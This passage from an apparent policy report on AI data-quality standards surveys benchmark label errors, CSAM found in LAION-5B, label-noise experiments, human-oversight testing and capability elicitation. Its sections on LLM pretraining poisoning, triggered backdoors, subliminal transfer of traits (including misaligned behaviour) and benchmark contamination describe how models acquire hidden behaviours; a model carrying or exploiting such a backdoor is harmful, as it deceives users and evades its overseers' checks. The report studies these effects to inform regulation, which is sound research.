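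Removing the faulty questions changed the rankings within subjects. In virology, one version of the language model Llama 3.1 rose from 16th place to joint first. But only 43 of the 100 virology questions remained, and it answered only one more correctly than the models in fifth place, so the rise is less dramatic than it sounds.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind GSM8K-Platinum, a cleaned version of the GSM8K test of school-level maths problems, in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*. They gave each question to several leading models and inspected those that any model got wrong. About 5% of the GSM8K questions were faulty. In one, a farmer has ten stalls in the first sentence and twenty in the next.

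This takes much less work than checking every question, but it gives only a minimum count of the faulty ones. If an ambiguous question leads every model to the same answer as the key, nobody reviews it. Checking a random sample can catch such questions, but it leaves most of the faulty ones in the dataset.

For most of the 15 benchmarks that Vendrow and colleagues cleaned, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from bad questions. The rest were real failures on easy tasks. Developers had largely overlooked these failures because once models scored about 95% on a test such as GSM8K, people tended to blame the remaining errors on the test.

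### Humanity's Last Exam

In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) set out to write questions that the best models could not answer. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, contributors competing for $500,000 in prizes submitted more than 70,000 questions. About 13,000 that leading models had failed went to human review, and the finished test contains 2,500.

That filter lets almost every wrong answer key through, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Suppose 5% of the 70,000 submissions had a wrong key. Nearly all of those 3,500 would pass, and they would make up about 27% of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers. The same thing can happen when a hospital builds a test set of "difficult" X-rays by choosing those on which its current system disagrees with the label.

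In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse used people and AI to check the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published literature. It found that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully.

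Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, went through all 2,500 questions in two stages. Outside experts first judged each question and answer, models made eight attempts at it, and internal experts decided whether to keep it as it was. Where a question could be repaired, two teams then proposed corrections independently and a third group settled the final version. The result was:

- 668 questions confirmed without changes
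- 1,143 revised
- 689 left as uncertain, with a note on the reason and the kind of expert who might resolve it

Ambiguous wording or a missing assumption was enough to keep a question out of the first group, so the 73% includes questions whose answers may have been correct.

Eight models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on the questions whose original wording or answer had been faulty. Zhai and colleagues treat the link between errors and the models' confidence as evidence that the revisions were right. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because models helped to check the answers, and bringing the answer key closer to the answers models tend to produce would raise scores even if those answers were wrong. The researchers also work for Alibaba, which develops its own language models.

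The Center for AI Safety, one of the exam's two organisers, now maintains a corrected edition called HLE-Rolling. Scale Labs, part of the other organiser, reports that a year of internal checks and outside feedback went into the version of 17 September 2026. That version also replaces some easy questions with harder ones, so comparing a model's scores on the two editions won't show how much the errors mattered.

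### Tests that fail good programs or pass bad ones

Programming benchmarks use software tests to check whether a program is correct, so a faulty test has the same effect as a wrong label. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real programming problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 from a pool of 1,699, each reviewed by three experts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports on 138 of the 500 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

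Many of the tests rejected correct programs because of details that were not in the problem description. In one case, the program had to contain a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared only in the tests. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

The 59.4% applies to the problems the model often failed, which were likely to include the most flawed ones. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. If those 82 were impossible, no model could legitimately score above about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. GPT-5.2 had nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them drew on the software's release notes. OpenAI concluded that models had been trained on parts of the benchmark and stopped reporting scores on it.

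A test can also accept programs that don't work. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) reports that AI agents found bugs in 589 programs that official tests had accepted, by writing new inputs for them. Anyone can confirm a bug by running the program on the same input, but describing the bug is harder. When a second AI model sorted a sample of 60 into categories, it agreed with the first model only 43% of the time.

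*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) reports a flaw in a released set of programs based on MBPP, a collection of short coding exercises. Each program came with three checks, but the released code never ran them, so 252 buggy programs passed along with all 533 supposedly correct ones. When the researchers ran the checks, every buggy program failed, as did 26 of the supposedly correct ones. An assessor who confirmed only that each program had a test would have missed the problem.

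### When careful annotators disagree

Discussion can resolve some disagreements about labels. The experts who reviewed ImageNet initially agreed on 77% of the photographs and then reached a consensus on the rest. In other cases there may be no single right answer. Of the 725 film reviews counted as errors in IMDB, only 173 had a majority for the opposite label, and the workers who checked them reached no majority on the other 552. The error rate is 2.9% if those 552 are counted as errors and 0.7% if they are not.

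Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.67 on whether virology questions in MMLU were faulty. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. If two annotators each mark 57% of questions as faulty, they will agree on 51% by chance, so a kappa of 0.67 means that they agree on about 84%.

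Phan and colleagues measured an expert disagreement rate of 15.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. For questions on biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18%, or 25% if a single dissenting reviewer counted as disagreement.

A standard can't require the correct label when competent people disagree about it, but it can require providers to disclose the disagreement. It could set the number of independent reviewers and the rule for combining their answers, and require providers to report how often the reviewers differed. It could also require providers to keep disputed items in a separate group, as Zhai and colleagues did, instead of deleting them. The label itself could record the spread of opinions, for example "three of five radiologists saw pneumonia", though few data sets contain that information.

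Suppose radiologists disagree about 50 of the 1,000 X-rays in a test set, and a system gives the agreed answer on 930 of the other 950. It scores 97.9% on the undisputed images and between 93% and 98% on the full set. A hospital would learn more from both figures than from either alone, particularly if its own patients resemble the disputed cases.

### Child abuse images in LAION-5B

The law allows no tolerance for some defects. Developers had used LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion links to captioned images, to help train popular image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Thiel (2023) found in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that the collection included links to images of child sexual abuse.

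Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, mainly used hashes, short codes computed from images, to compare the collection with lists of known abuse images without viewing the images. A cryptographic hash identifies exact copies of a known image, while a perceptual hash can also match resized or compressed copies. He also searched for images similar to the matches and used classification software. Outside organisations verified new candidates.

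The team examined about 32 million entries, less than 1% of the total, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023). They found 3,226 suspected cases of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them, the technology news site 404 Media reported. The search covered only part of the collection, so the true number was probably higher.

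The collection's creator, a German non-profit also called LAION, had tried to filter out such material before the original release. It took the data offline when the findings came out. In its notice, LAION said it had a "zero tolerance policy for illegal content" and that EU data protection law required it to delete these data immediately.

Eight months later, LAION published a new version, Re-LAION-5B, after checking the links and images against hash lists from Stanford and from British and Canadian child-protection organisations (LAION, 2024). It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had reported, and about 5.5 billion pairs of images and captions remained, according to The Decoder. Many of the removed links were probably dead already.

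A percentage limit would not have helped here, because the removed links made up about one in 2.5 million links. A random sample of 4,000 items, the size of the manual check in China's standard, would have had a 0.2% chance of including any of them.

LAION describes the new version as cleaned of "known links to suspected CSAM" (child sexual abuse material). This criterion defines zero by a named test, as the FDA's "no residue" rule for animal drugs does. It is sensible because it targets the defect directly, and it becomes stricter whenever the organisations add images to their lists, provided somebody repeats the check. But the check can't detect abuse images that nobody has reported yet, and a website's owner can change the image behind a link afterwards.

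Cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on it. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, Thiel praised the improvements but called for withdrawing "tainted models" that could still produce child abuse images. One such model, an older version of Stable Diffusion, was easy to obtain until the week of the cleaned dataset's release, when the company Runway ML removed it from a public site.

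### Which data and harms the audits leave out

Apart from the audit of LAION-5B, these audits were of test sets that anyone can download. The AI Act also covers providers' private training data, which outsiders can't check for errors. Northcutt and colleagues expect many companies' data to have more errors than the well-known test sets, which are relatively clean because they involve simpler tasks or were carefully curated. But the researchers didn't measure such data, and a company with trained radiologists might well label its data more accurately than the creators of ImageNet did.

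Auditors also check only the items that a data set contains, so they don't find out which patients are missing from it.

The audits count errors without measuring the harm they cause. For example, confident learning found 645 pictures of missiles in ImageNet labelled "projectile", which is barely an error. Several of the audits measured changes in scores or rankings, but none measured how wrong labels affected patients, job applicants or anyone else subject to a system's decisions.

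## Experiments on how much the remaining data errors matter

Audits count the errors in a data set. To find out how errors affect a trained system, researchers deliberately add known errors to the data, train a system on it and compare that system with one trained on cleaner data. These experiments test an assumption behind every tolerance, that a lower error rate makes a system safer. The assumption holds for some errors, but for others, their location or absolute number matters much more than the rate.

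### Random errors mostly cancel out

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) found in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* that image classifiers can learn from data in which most labels are wrong. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added increasing numbers of randomly labelled ones. With 100 random labels for every correct one, a network still recognised over 90% of new handwritten digits. On the small photographs in CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed above 85% with ten random labels for every correct one.

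Random mistakes point in every direction, so the correct answer remains the most common one. Suppose there are K categories, and a share η of the labels is wrong and spread evenly over the other K − 1 categories. The correct label is still the most common as long as

1 − η > η / (K − 1), which is the same as η < (K − 1) / K

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* that certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow, provided the share of wrong labels stays below a threshold. This threshold is 90% for ten digits and 50% for a choice between "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia".

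The system still needs enough correct labels. In the digit experiment, reaching 90% accuracy required about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were 50. Accuracy was measured on correctly labelled test images, which a provider may not have.

### Errors concentrated in one group

Labellers' mistakes are rarely random. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 labelled X-rays, of which 1,000 come from a portable scanner used for patients too ill to leave their beds. The portable images are blurry, and 200 of them have the wrong label. If all the other labels are correct, the error rate is 20% among the portable images and 2% overall.

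Suppose that 250 of the portable images show pneumonia and that all 200 errors are missed cases. Then 80% of the pneumonia cases in the group are labelled "no pneumonia". A system that can recognise portable images will probably learn to label most of these cases "no pneumonia" too. If the test set has the same fault, the system can score 100% while missing four out of five cases among the sickest patients. If the same 200 errors were spread at random over all 10,000 images, they would affect only about five of the group's pneumonia cases.

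Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, ran a similar experiment on 192,090 mammograms. They trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, to separate dense breast tissue from less dense tissue. They then changed the labels of 30% of the patients in one of the two "dense" categories, but only within a chosen group. When the group was a random third of the images, about 4.5% of all labels became wrong and the system barely changed. When it was the images from Fujifilm machines, which made up 2.7% of the collection, only about 0.35% of all labels became wrong, but the damage was much greater:

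| Where the wrong labels were | Share of all labels | Dense cases found in that group, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random third of the images | about 4.5% | 91.6% | 91.0% |
| Images from Fujifilm machines | about 0.35% | 92.3% | 75.0% |

Results for the other manufacturers' images hardly changed in the Fujifilm experiment, so the problem would not have been obvious from overall accuracy. The network could tell the machines apart perfectly, which let it learn a separate, wrong rule for one of them. False alarms on Fujifilm images also fell, from 6.9% to 1.3%, because the system had become less likely to call those images dense. A separate cut-off for them might have recovered some of the missed cases, but only after someone noticed the problem.

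Errors in the validation labels made the system miss more dense cases. The researchers used the validation set to choose the cut-off above which the system classifies an image as dense, allowing 10% false alarms. When they mislabelled training images from Hologic, the largest manufacturer, the system found 89.8% of the dense cases among Hologic images if the validation labels were correct, but only 51.8% if they had the same errors. The faulty validation labels caused many correct "dense" answers to be counted as false alarms, so the cut-off rose to stay within the 10% limit. This supports Article 10's requirement that validation data meet the same standard of correctness as training data.

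The errors in this study were artificial, and the groups were makes of machine, not kinds of patient. Still, it is good evidence that an overall error rate can predict harm poorly. The harm is also hard to correct afterwards. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports that standard methods for handling noisy labels and unfairness failed to close the gap between groups when one group's labels were systematically wrong. A new method that uses the cleaner group as a reference reduced the gap from 21.0% to 8.9%. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) tests error rates of up to 60% within minority groups and calls such concentrated noise a "previously overlooked challenge".

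A standard could set limits for each group and each category as well as for the whole data set. In the hospital example, a limit of 5% on wrong labels among pneumonia cases from each type of scanner would have caught the problem.

### When the number matters more than the percentage

Developers pretrain a large language model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the public web, and then fine-tune it on smaller, selected sets. An attacker who can publish web pages may be able to slip harmful documents into the pretraining data.

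*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that a nearly constant number of harmful documents was enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of every size tested. Researchers had previously described poisoning attacks by the percentage of the data that the attacker controlled. This suggested that large models would be safer, because even a small percentage of their data is more text than an attacker could practically supply. The paper's team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute among others, pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Fine-tuning gave a similar result, and a hundredfold increase in clean examples made little difference.

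This is a serious problem for percentage limits. A limit of 1% permits a thousand times as many harmful documents in a collection of a billion as in one of a million. If an attack needs roughly the same number in both, the limit protects the larger model less. To give constant protection, the permitted percentage would have to fall tenfold whenever the collection grew tenfold. Random sampling could not check such a limit, since a clean sample of 4,000 documents rules out only shares above about 0.075%, far more than the attacks needed. China's 5% rule for sources of training data can reduce ordinary bad content, but it offers almost no defence against planted documents.

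The result covers only simple planted behaviours, such as producing nonsense after a particular phrase, and further training on clean text weakened at least one of them. The researchers did not test whether the behaviours would survive the safety training that commercial models receive. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tried to plant a more complex behaviour in a four-billion-parameter model, using a single training run per setting. At the lower levels of contamination, the behaviour appeared on at most 1.4% of prompts, so the number of documents needed probably depends on what the attacker wants the model to do.

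Adding clean data can make a planted behaviour stronger. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained a small network to read digits, with some mislabelled examples that carried a distinctive mark. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled, unmarked digits lowered the percentage of bad data but raised the rate at which other marked digits triggered the planted mistake from 9.8% to 60.5%. Their explanation is that bad examples alone don't show whether the unwanted answer goes with the task or with the mark, and the clean examples show that it goes with the mark.

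Similar effects appeared in two language models, of about four and eight billion parameters, but the harmful effect was milder. In one model, the share of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7% when its instructions resembled those in the bad examples, but did not rise under ordinary instructions. Even so, a provider that tests each data source separately could approve one that becomes harmful only in combination with others. American food law forbids diluting a bad lot, and diluting bad training data can even increase the harm.

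### When the percentage does matter

An experiment with image generators found the opposite. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on collections that differed in size and share of unsafe images, such as those showing violence or nudity. Each trained version then generated 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts meant to elicit unsafe content, and automatic classifiers judged the results.

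| Training images | Unsafe images | Unsafe share | Unsafe pictures produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |
| 8.6 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |

The same 96,000 unsafe images did more harm in a collection of one million than in one of 7.9 million. When the share of unsafe images stayed at 9.6%, having more than eight times as many made almost no difference. A percentage limit therefore makes sense for this kind of content.

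The two findings are compatible if the type of defect determines which measure matters. A planted trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else in the data, so the model learns little about it from ordinary text. Violence and nudity, by contrast, are part of the general mix that an image model learns to reproduce. This explanation is plausible, but neither study tested it directly.

Even for unsafe images, cleaning the training data didn't make the model safe. When the researchers removed every image that any of four classifiers had flagged, 13.6% of the pictures the model generated were still unsafe, probably because it could combine harmless elements into harmful scenes. Further training on entirely safe images raised the share of unsafe pictures from 16.6% to 25.3% for the 0% model in the table. Contamination had no measurable effect on pictures from harmless prompts. The classifiers flagged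 about 1% of these as unsafe for every model.

Overall quality also depends on the percentage of bad data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a growing share of the text used to pretrain language models and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. If ε is the corrupted share, the relative loss of quality was approximately

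Δ = C × ε^a

where C and a are numbers fitted to the results. Both rose with the size of the model and also changed during training. A committee therefore could not take the harm that 2% corruption does in a small model and assume the same for a large one.

### Toxic text that made a model easier to control

A standard that counts bad data is based on the assumption that removing it improves the finished product. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, challenged that assumption for toxic language. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on the same clean web text and added posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, as 0% to 25% of the total.

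More toxic data made the untreated model more toxic, as one would expect. The researchers then tried several ways of making the models behave better. One was steering, which identifies the internal activity associated with toxicity and pushes it in the other direction while the model writes. Another was preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher means more toxic:

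| Treatment | Clean data only | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

After every treatment, the model trained on some toxic text was less toxic than the one trained only on clean text. Li and colleagues think it had formed a clearer internal concept of toxicity, which the treatments could suppress without disturbing much else. Weak steering of this model reduced toxicity further than strong steering of the clean one, and did less damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary text. With steering, the benefit of including toxic data peaked at about 10% and shrank at higher proportions.

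An assessor who looked only at the data would have preferred the model that turned out worse after treatment. But the experiment used a very small model, and the best result depended on keeping steering switched on. Anyone who downloads the model could switch the steering off and get the more toxic version. For an openly released model, clean data may still be the safer choice.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

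Filtering worked much better against dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), with and without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their filter worked in two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms from a blocklist. About 91% of the documents contained too few to need further review.
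2. A small classification model read the rest and decided which to remove.

One version used only the blocklist and removed every document it caught, including a lot of harmless science.

The filtered models did much worse on questions about the dangerous topics, and in one format they did no better than guessing. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood this training more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after pretraining.

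Filtering did not stop the models from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. The tests also used multiple-choice questions about relatively harmless related knowledge, so they were only a very indirect measure of whether a model could help a novice make a weapon.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that their result differs from the one on toxic text because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small part of the training data, and a model that never sees those documents cannot easily work it out. Toxicity is a tendency that needs no special facts, and a model may need examples of it to learn what to avoid. The image experiment partly fits this explanation, since unsafe training images strongly affected generated nudity, which a model has to know how to draw, but had no consistent effect on hateful scenes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*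 (2026) also finds that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. By contrast, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that its results on removing capabilities probably extend to undesirable behaviour, but it did not test this.

If the distinction is right, a standard can reasonably require removing certain content to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, but it would do better to test the finished system for toxic or discriminatory behaviour.

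### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

Both filters and human inspectors rely on being able to see what is wrong with an item. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a case in which there was nothing to see, which they called subliminal learning. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment as follows:

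1. They told a "teacher" model to love a particular animal or public figure.
2. They asked it to continue lists of random numbers.
3. They removed any answer that contained something other than properly formatted numbers.
4. They fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists.
5. They asked the student about its favourites.

In the most extreme case, a student based on the model Qwen2.5-7B and trained on a biased teacher's lists of numbers named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on a neutral teacher's lists. A statistical classifier trained to tell the two teachers' lists apart scored only 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. No content rule could have excluded these data, because the lists contained only numbers.

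The effect varies a lot. Van der Weijden and colleagues found it weaker in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral-8B, and some students became less likely to name the teacher's favourite animal. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that the effect comes from LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers when the instructions matched those used in training, but in no more than 20% when they differed.

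These are good reasons to doubt that the original result applies to every model, but developers use LoRA widely, so it still matters in practice. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) also reports the effect in eight new fine-tuning tasks, and *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports it when a model paraphrased ordinary text, although only two of the five traits passed on strongly. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), a trait that reaches the first student can fade slowly as each student teaches the next.

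Most of these traits were harmless preferences, but the 2025 study also covered misaligned behaviour. A provider that trains a test model on each new batch of data could still miss such traits. Clarke and colleagues found that a student trained only on number lists from a German-speaking teacher never answered in German, but a student trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary ones did so in 72% of its answers to prompts containing a particular name.

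Recording where the data came from protects better here than inspecting its content. The effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same original model, so a provider could avoid training on text from a misbehaving model that shares its own system's origin. This would not exclude every case, since *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models if the teacher answers a broad enough range of questions. But the effect is still a good argument for the process duties in Article 10 on recording the origin of data, because an inspector can measure so little in the product itself.

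### From small models to products in use

The researchers controlled the data in these experiments, so they could show that a particular defect caused a particular change, which audits cannot do. A single well-run experiment, such as the one on mammograms, can also refute the claim that fewer errors always mean less harm.

These experiments can't determine what limit on data errors a standard should set. Souly and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion parameters, but leading commercial models are much larger and receive far more training after the first stage. That extra training might remove a planted behaviour, or it might undo the benefit of clean data, as it partly did for the image generators. Tripling the size of the image model hardly changed its results, but Halder and colleagues found that larger language models were more sensitive to corruption. The researchers also measured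 test scores and automatic judgements, not missed diagnoses in a hospital or unfair rejections by an employer.

A provider can better estimate how much the remaining errors matter by running such experiments on its own system. For an X-ray classifier the cost should be modest, since even the billion-parameter model in the toxicity study took less than 12 hours per version to train on 16 specialised chips. Repeating the pretraining of a leading language model for every error rate would be far too expensive, so its provider would have to extrapolate from smaller versions.

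A standard that required such tests would have to specify which data to put the errors in. A provider that added them at random could truthfully report that its system tolerates 10% wrong labels, even if a tenth as many errors, concentrated in one group of patients, would make it dangerous.

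## Tests of whether people understand what an AI system can do

Overseers can learn about a high-risk system's limitations only if somebody has found them, whether the law requires them to understand the system "fully" or "properly". Finding limitations is mostly the developer's job. A radiologist who has to know when to distrust an X-ray system, for example, relies largely on its developer to find out what it can and cannot do. Psychologists have good methods for testing what overseers understand. Developers use capability evaluations, which give an AI model tasks and record how many it completes, but the results are much harder to interpret than those of tests on overseers.

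### Checklists and experiments

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check human oversight. The first is a checklist that turns each line of Article 14 of the EU AI Act into an item for an auditor to tick. The auditor checks, for example, that the overseer has had adequate training and been made aware that people tend to trust AI too much, and that the system has a stop button. The second is an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers measure whether the overseers notice wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and correct the outputs accurately.

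Checklists take few resources, but an overseer can satisfy every item and still be bad at the job. Experiments measure how well the overseer does the job, but they require people trained in psychology or a related field, and results from one workplace may not hold in another. Nobody has settled how often to repeat them, such as after each software update or change of staff. Langer and colleagues also warn that without concrete standards virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, because a company can always argue in hindsight that it chose the best option.

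One proposal combines checklists with experiments, using an experiment only when the checklist gives no clear result. But checklists usually give a clear result, since they record whether training took place, so few experiments would be run. It would make more sense to require experiments wherever a missed error could seriously hurt someone. The draft European standard on oversight has a clause on testing for automation bias, so the committee drafting it may be moving in that direction.

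Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to understand and monitor the system. A provider could test this before the sale by recruiting typical radiologists, giving them the manual and the interface, and measuring how many of the system's wrong readings they catch. The hospital would still have to test its own staff.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how well people pick out something that matters from everything else, and Langer and Baum applied it to AI oversight in an earlier paper. It needs two counts:

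- hit rate, H = wrong outputs that the overseer flags / all wrong outputs
- false-alarm rate, F = correct outputs that the overseer flags / all correct outputs

Sensitivity, written d′, combines them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84, 20% becomes −0.84 and 4% becomes −1.75. A sensitivity of zero means the overseer is as likely to flag a correct output as a wrong one.

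Suppose an X-ray system reads 1,000 images and gets 50 wrong. Three radiologists check its work. Each has attended the training, been warned against trusting AI too much and learned where the stop button is, so they all pass the checklist.

| Overseer | Wrong readings flagged | Correct readings flagged | Sensitivity | Errors left if every flag reverses the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 50 (20%) | 38 of 950 (4%) | 0.91 | 78 |
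| B | 40 of 50 (80%) | 475 of 950 (50%) | 0.84 | 485 |
| C | 40 of 50 (80%) | 38 of 950 (4%) | 2.59 | 48 |

Overseer A misses 40 of the 50 errors but still judges 92% of the images correctly. Someone who approved everything without looking would be right on 95%, so overall accuracy is useless as a pass mark here. If each flag reverses the system's reading, A raises the number of errors from 50 to 78, and the hospital would do better with no overseer. Even C barely helps, because correct readings outnumber wrong ones by 19 to one, so even a low rate of false alarms cancels out many of the hits. Sending flagged images to a second radiologist would avoid most of this damage but take up that person's time.

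Overseer B catches four times as many errors as A, but only because B objects more often. B is no better at telling correct readings from incorrect ones. A standard that required only a hit rate of at least 80% would pass B, who flags half of all correct readings, so it would also need a limit on false alarms. A warning about automation bias might only make an overseer like A object as often as B, without making them better at recognizing errors.

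Testing one person gives only a rough estimate. If a radiologist catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate is about 56% to 94%. Catching 160 of 200 narrows the interval to about 74% to 85%. Planted errors are also more frequent than real ones, and people who know they are being tested probably look harder than they do in ordinary work.

### A biased adviser and 1,411 professionals

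Article 14 wants overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias (too much trust in the machine), which is easy to tick off but may not change what they do. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested something close to this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre:

1. They recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany as "applicants". Each added up numbers for five minutes and also decided how much of an invested loan to pay back.
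2. They trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models could use gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models could not use either.
3. They asked 1,411 professionals from personnel departments and banks to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third had advice from a fair model and a third had advice from a generic one.
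4. They paid the professionals according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed.

Everyone who got advice also saw how each characteristic contributed to an applicant's grade. The researchers told the generic group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no measurable difference to reliance, since the professionals followed the generic models as readily as the fair ones. They didn't follow either very closely, picking the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time even when the model's grades were two points apart. But the advice still affected who got chosen. Professionals favoured women when they worked without a model, showed no gender preference with a fair model, and favoured men with a generic one. The generic models also led to discrimination against Italians.

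Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. In the terms used above, automation bias lowers the hit rate, while algorithm aversion raises the false-alarm rate. They also write that participants overrode the fair models to suit their own preferences, but this is less certain, because participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with a fair model as with a generic model or no model.

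The experiment is good evidence against relying on warnings and explanations, since these participants had both. It is weaker evidence about whether people can catch errors. The pay rewarded good performance, not fairness, and most participants would have earned more by following either kind of model. Nobody had asked them to look for bias, and a single pair might not have revealed it anyway, because choosing a man over a woman is not wrong in itself and the pattern appears only over many decisions. The researchers recommend regularly monitoring the decisions themselves, and the Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), also calls for more than human checks.

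The thirteen participants in follow-up interviews and workshops tended to put their company's interests above their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They also complained that they never found out whether a decision had been right, which is feedback that a radiologist, for example, would need to learn when to distrust an AI system.

### Whether explanations help

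Both groups that received advice in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also received explanations, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of explanations. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine report a more direct test, in which people did not learn to disregard an algorithm's poor recommendations even after receiving an explanation of how it worked and using it for several rounds.

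The same article gives examples of oversight that worked. People have taken over from self-driving cars in time, British child welfare workers have corrected bad algorithmic advice, and chatbot users often spot invented facts. In each case the person probably had information of their own, such as a view of the road or knowledge of the family. An explanation comes from the system that made the mistake, so it may add little to what the overseer can check. This interpretation fits the examples, but establishing it would require controlled comparisons of different kinds of explanation, which Langer and colleagues also propose.

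Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, concludes that regulators should require tests of human oversight, and that nobody should rely on oversight if the tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes matters worse. Under this rule, a provider whose radiologists resembled overseer A could no longer count human review as a safeguard. It would have to make the system itself more accurate or limit where hospitals use it.

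### Why a capability score is a lower bound

Developers test whether a model can break into computers by giving it hacking tasks and counting how many it completes. The count depends on the model's instructions, software tools, computing time and number of tries. Evaluators call getting the best performance out of a model "elicitation". A success proves that the model can do the task, but a failure may only reflect poor elicitation, so the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

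The number of attempts alone can greatly change the result, just as redrawing a sample helps a bad batch pass. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on 20% of them has a 67% chance of at least one success in five attempts and 89% in ten. How much this matters depends on whether the user can recognise a success. A hacker can run each program and keep the one that works, but someone with ten different laboratory procedures may have no quick way to find the right one.

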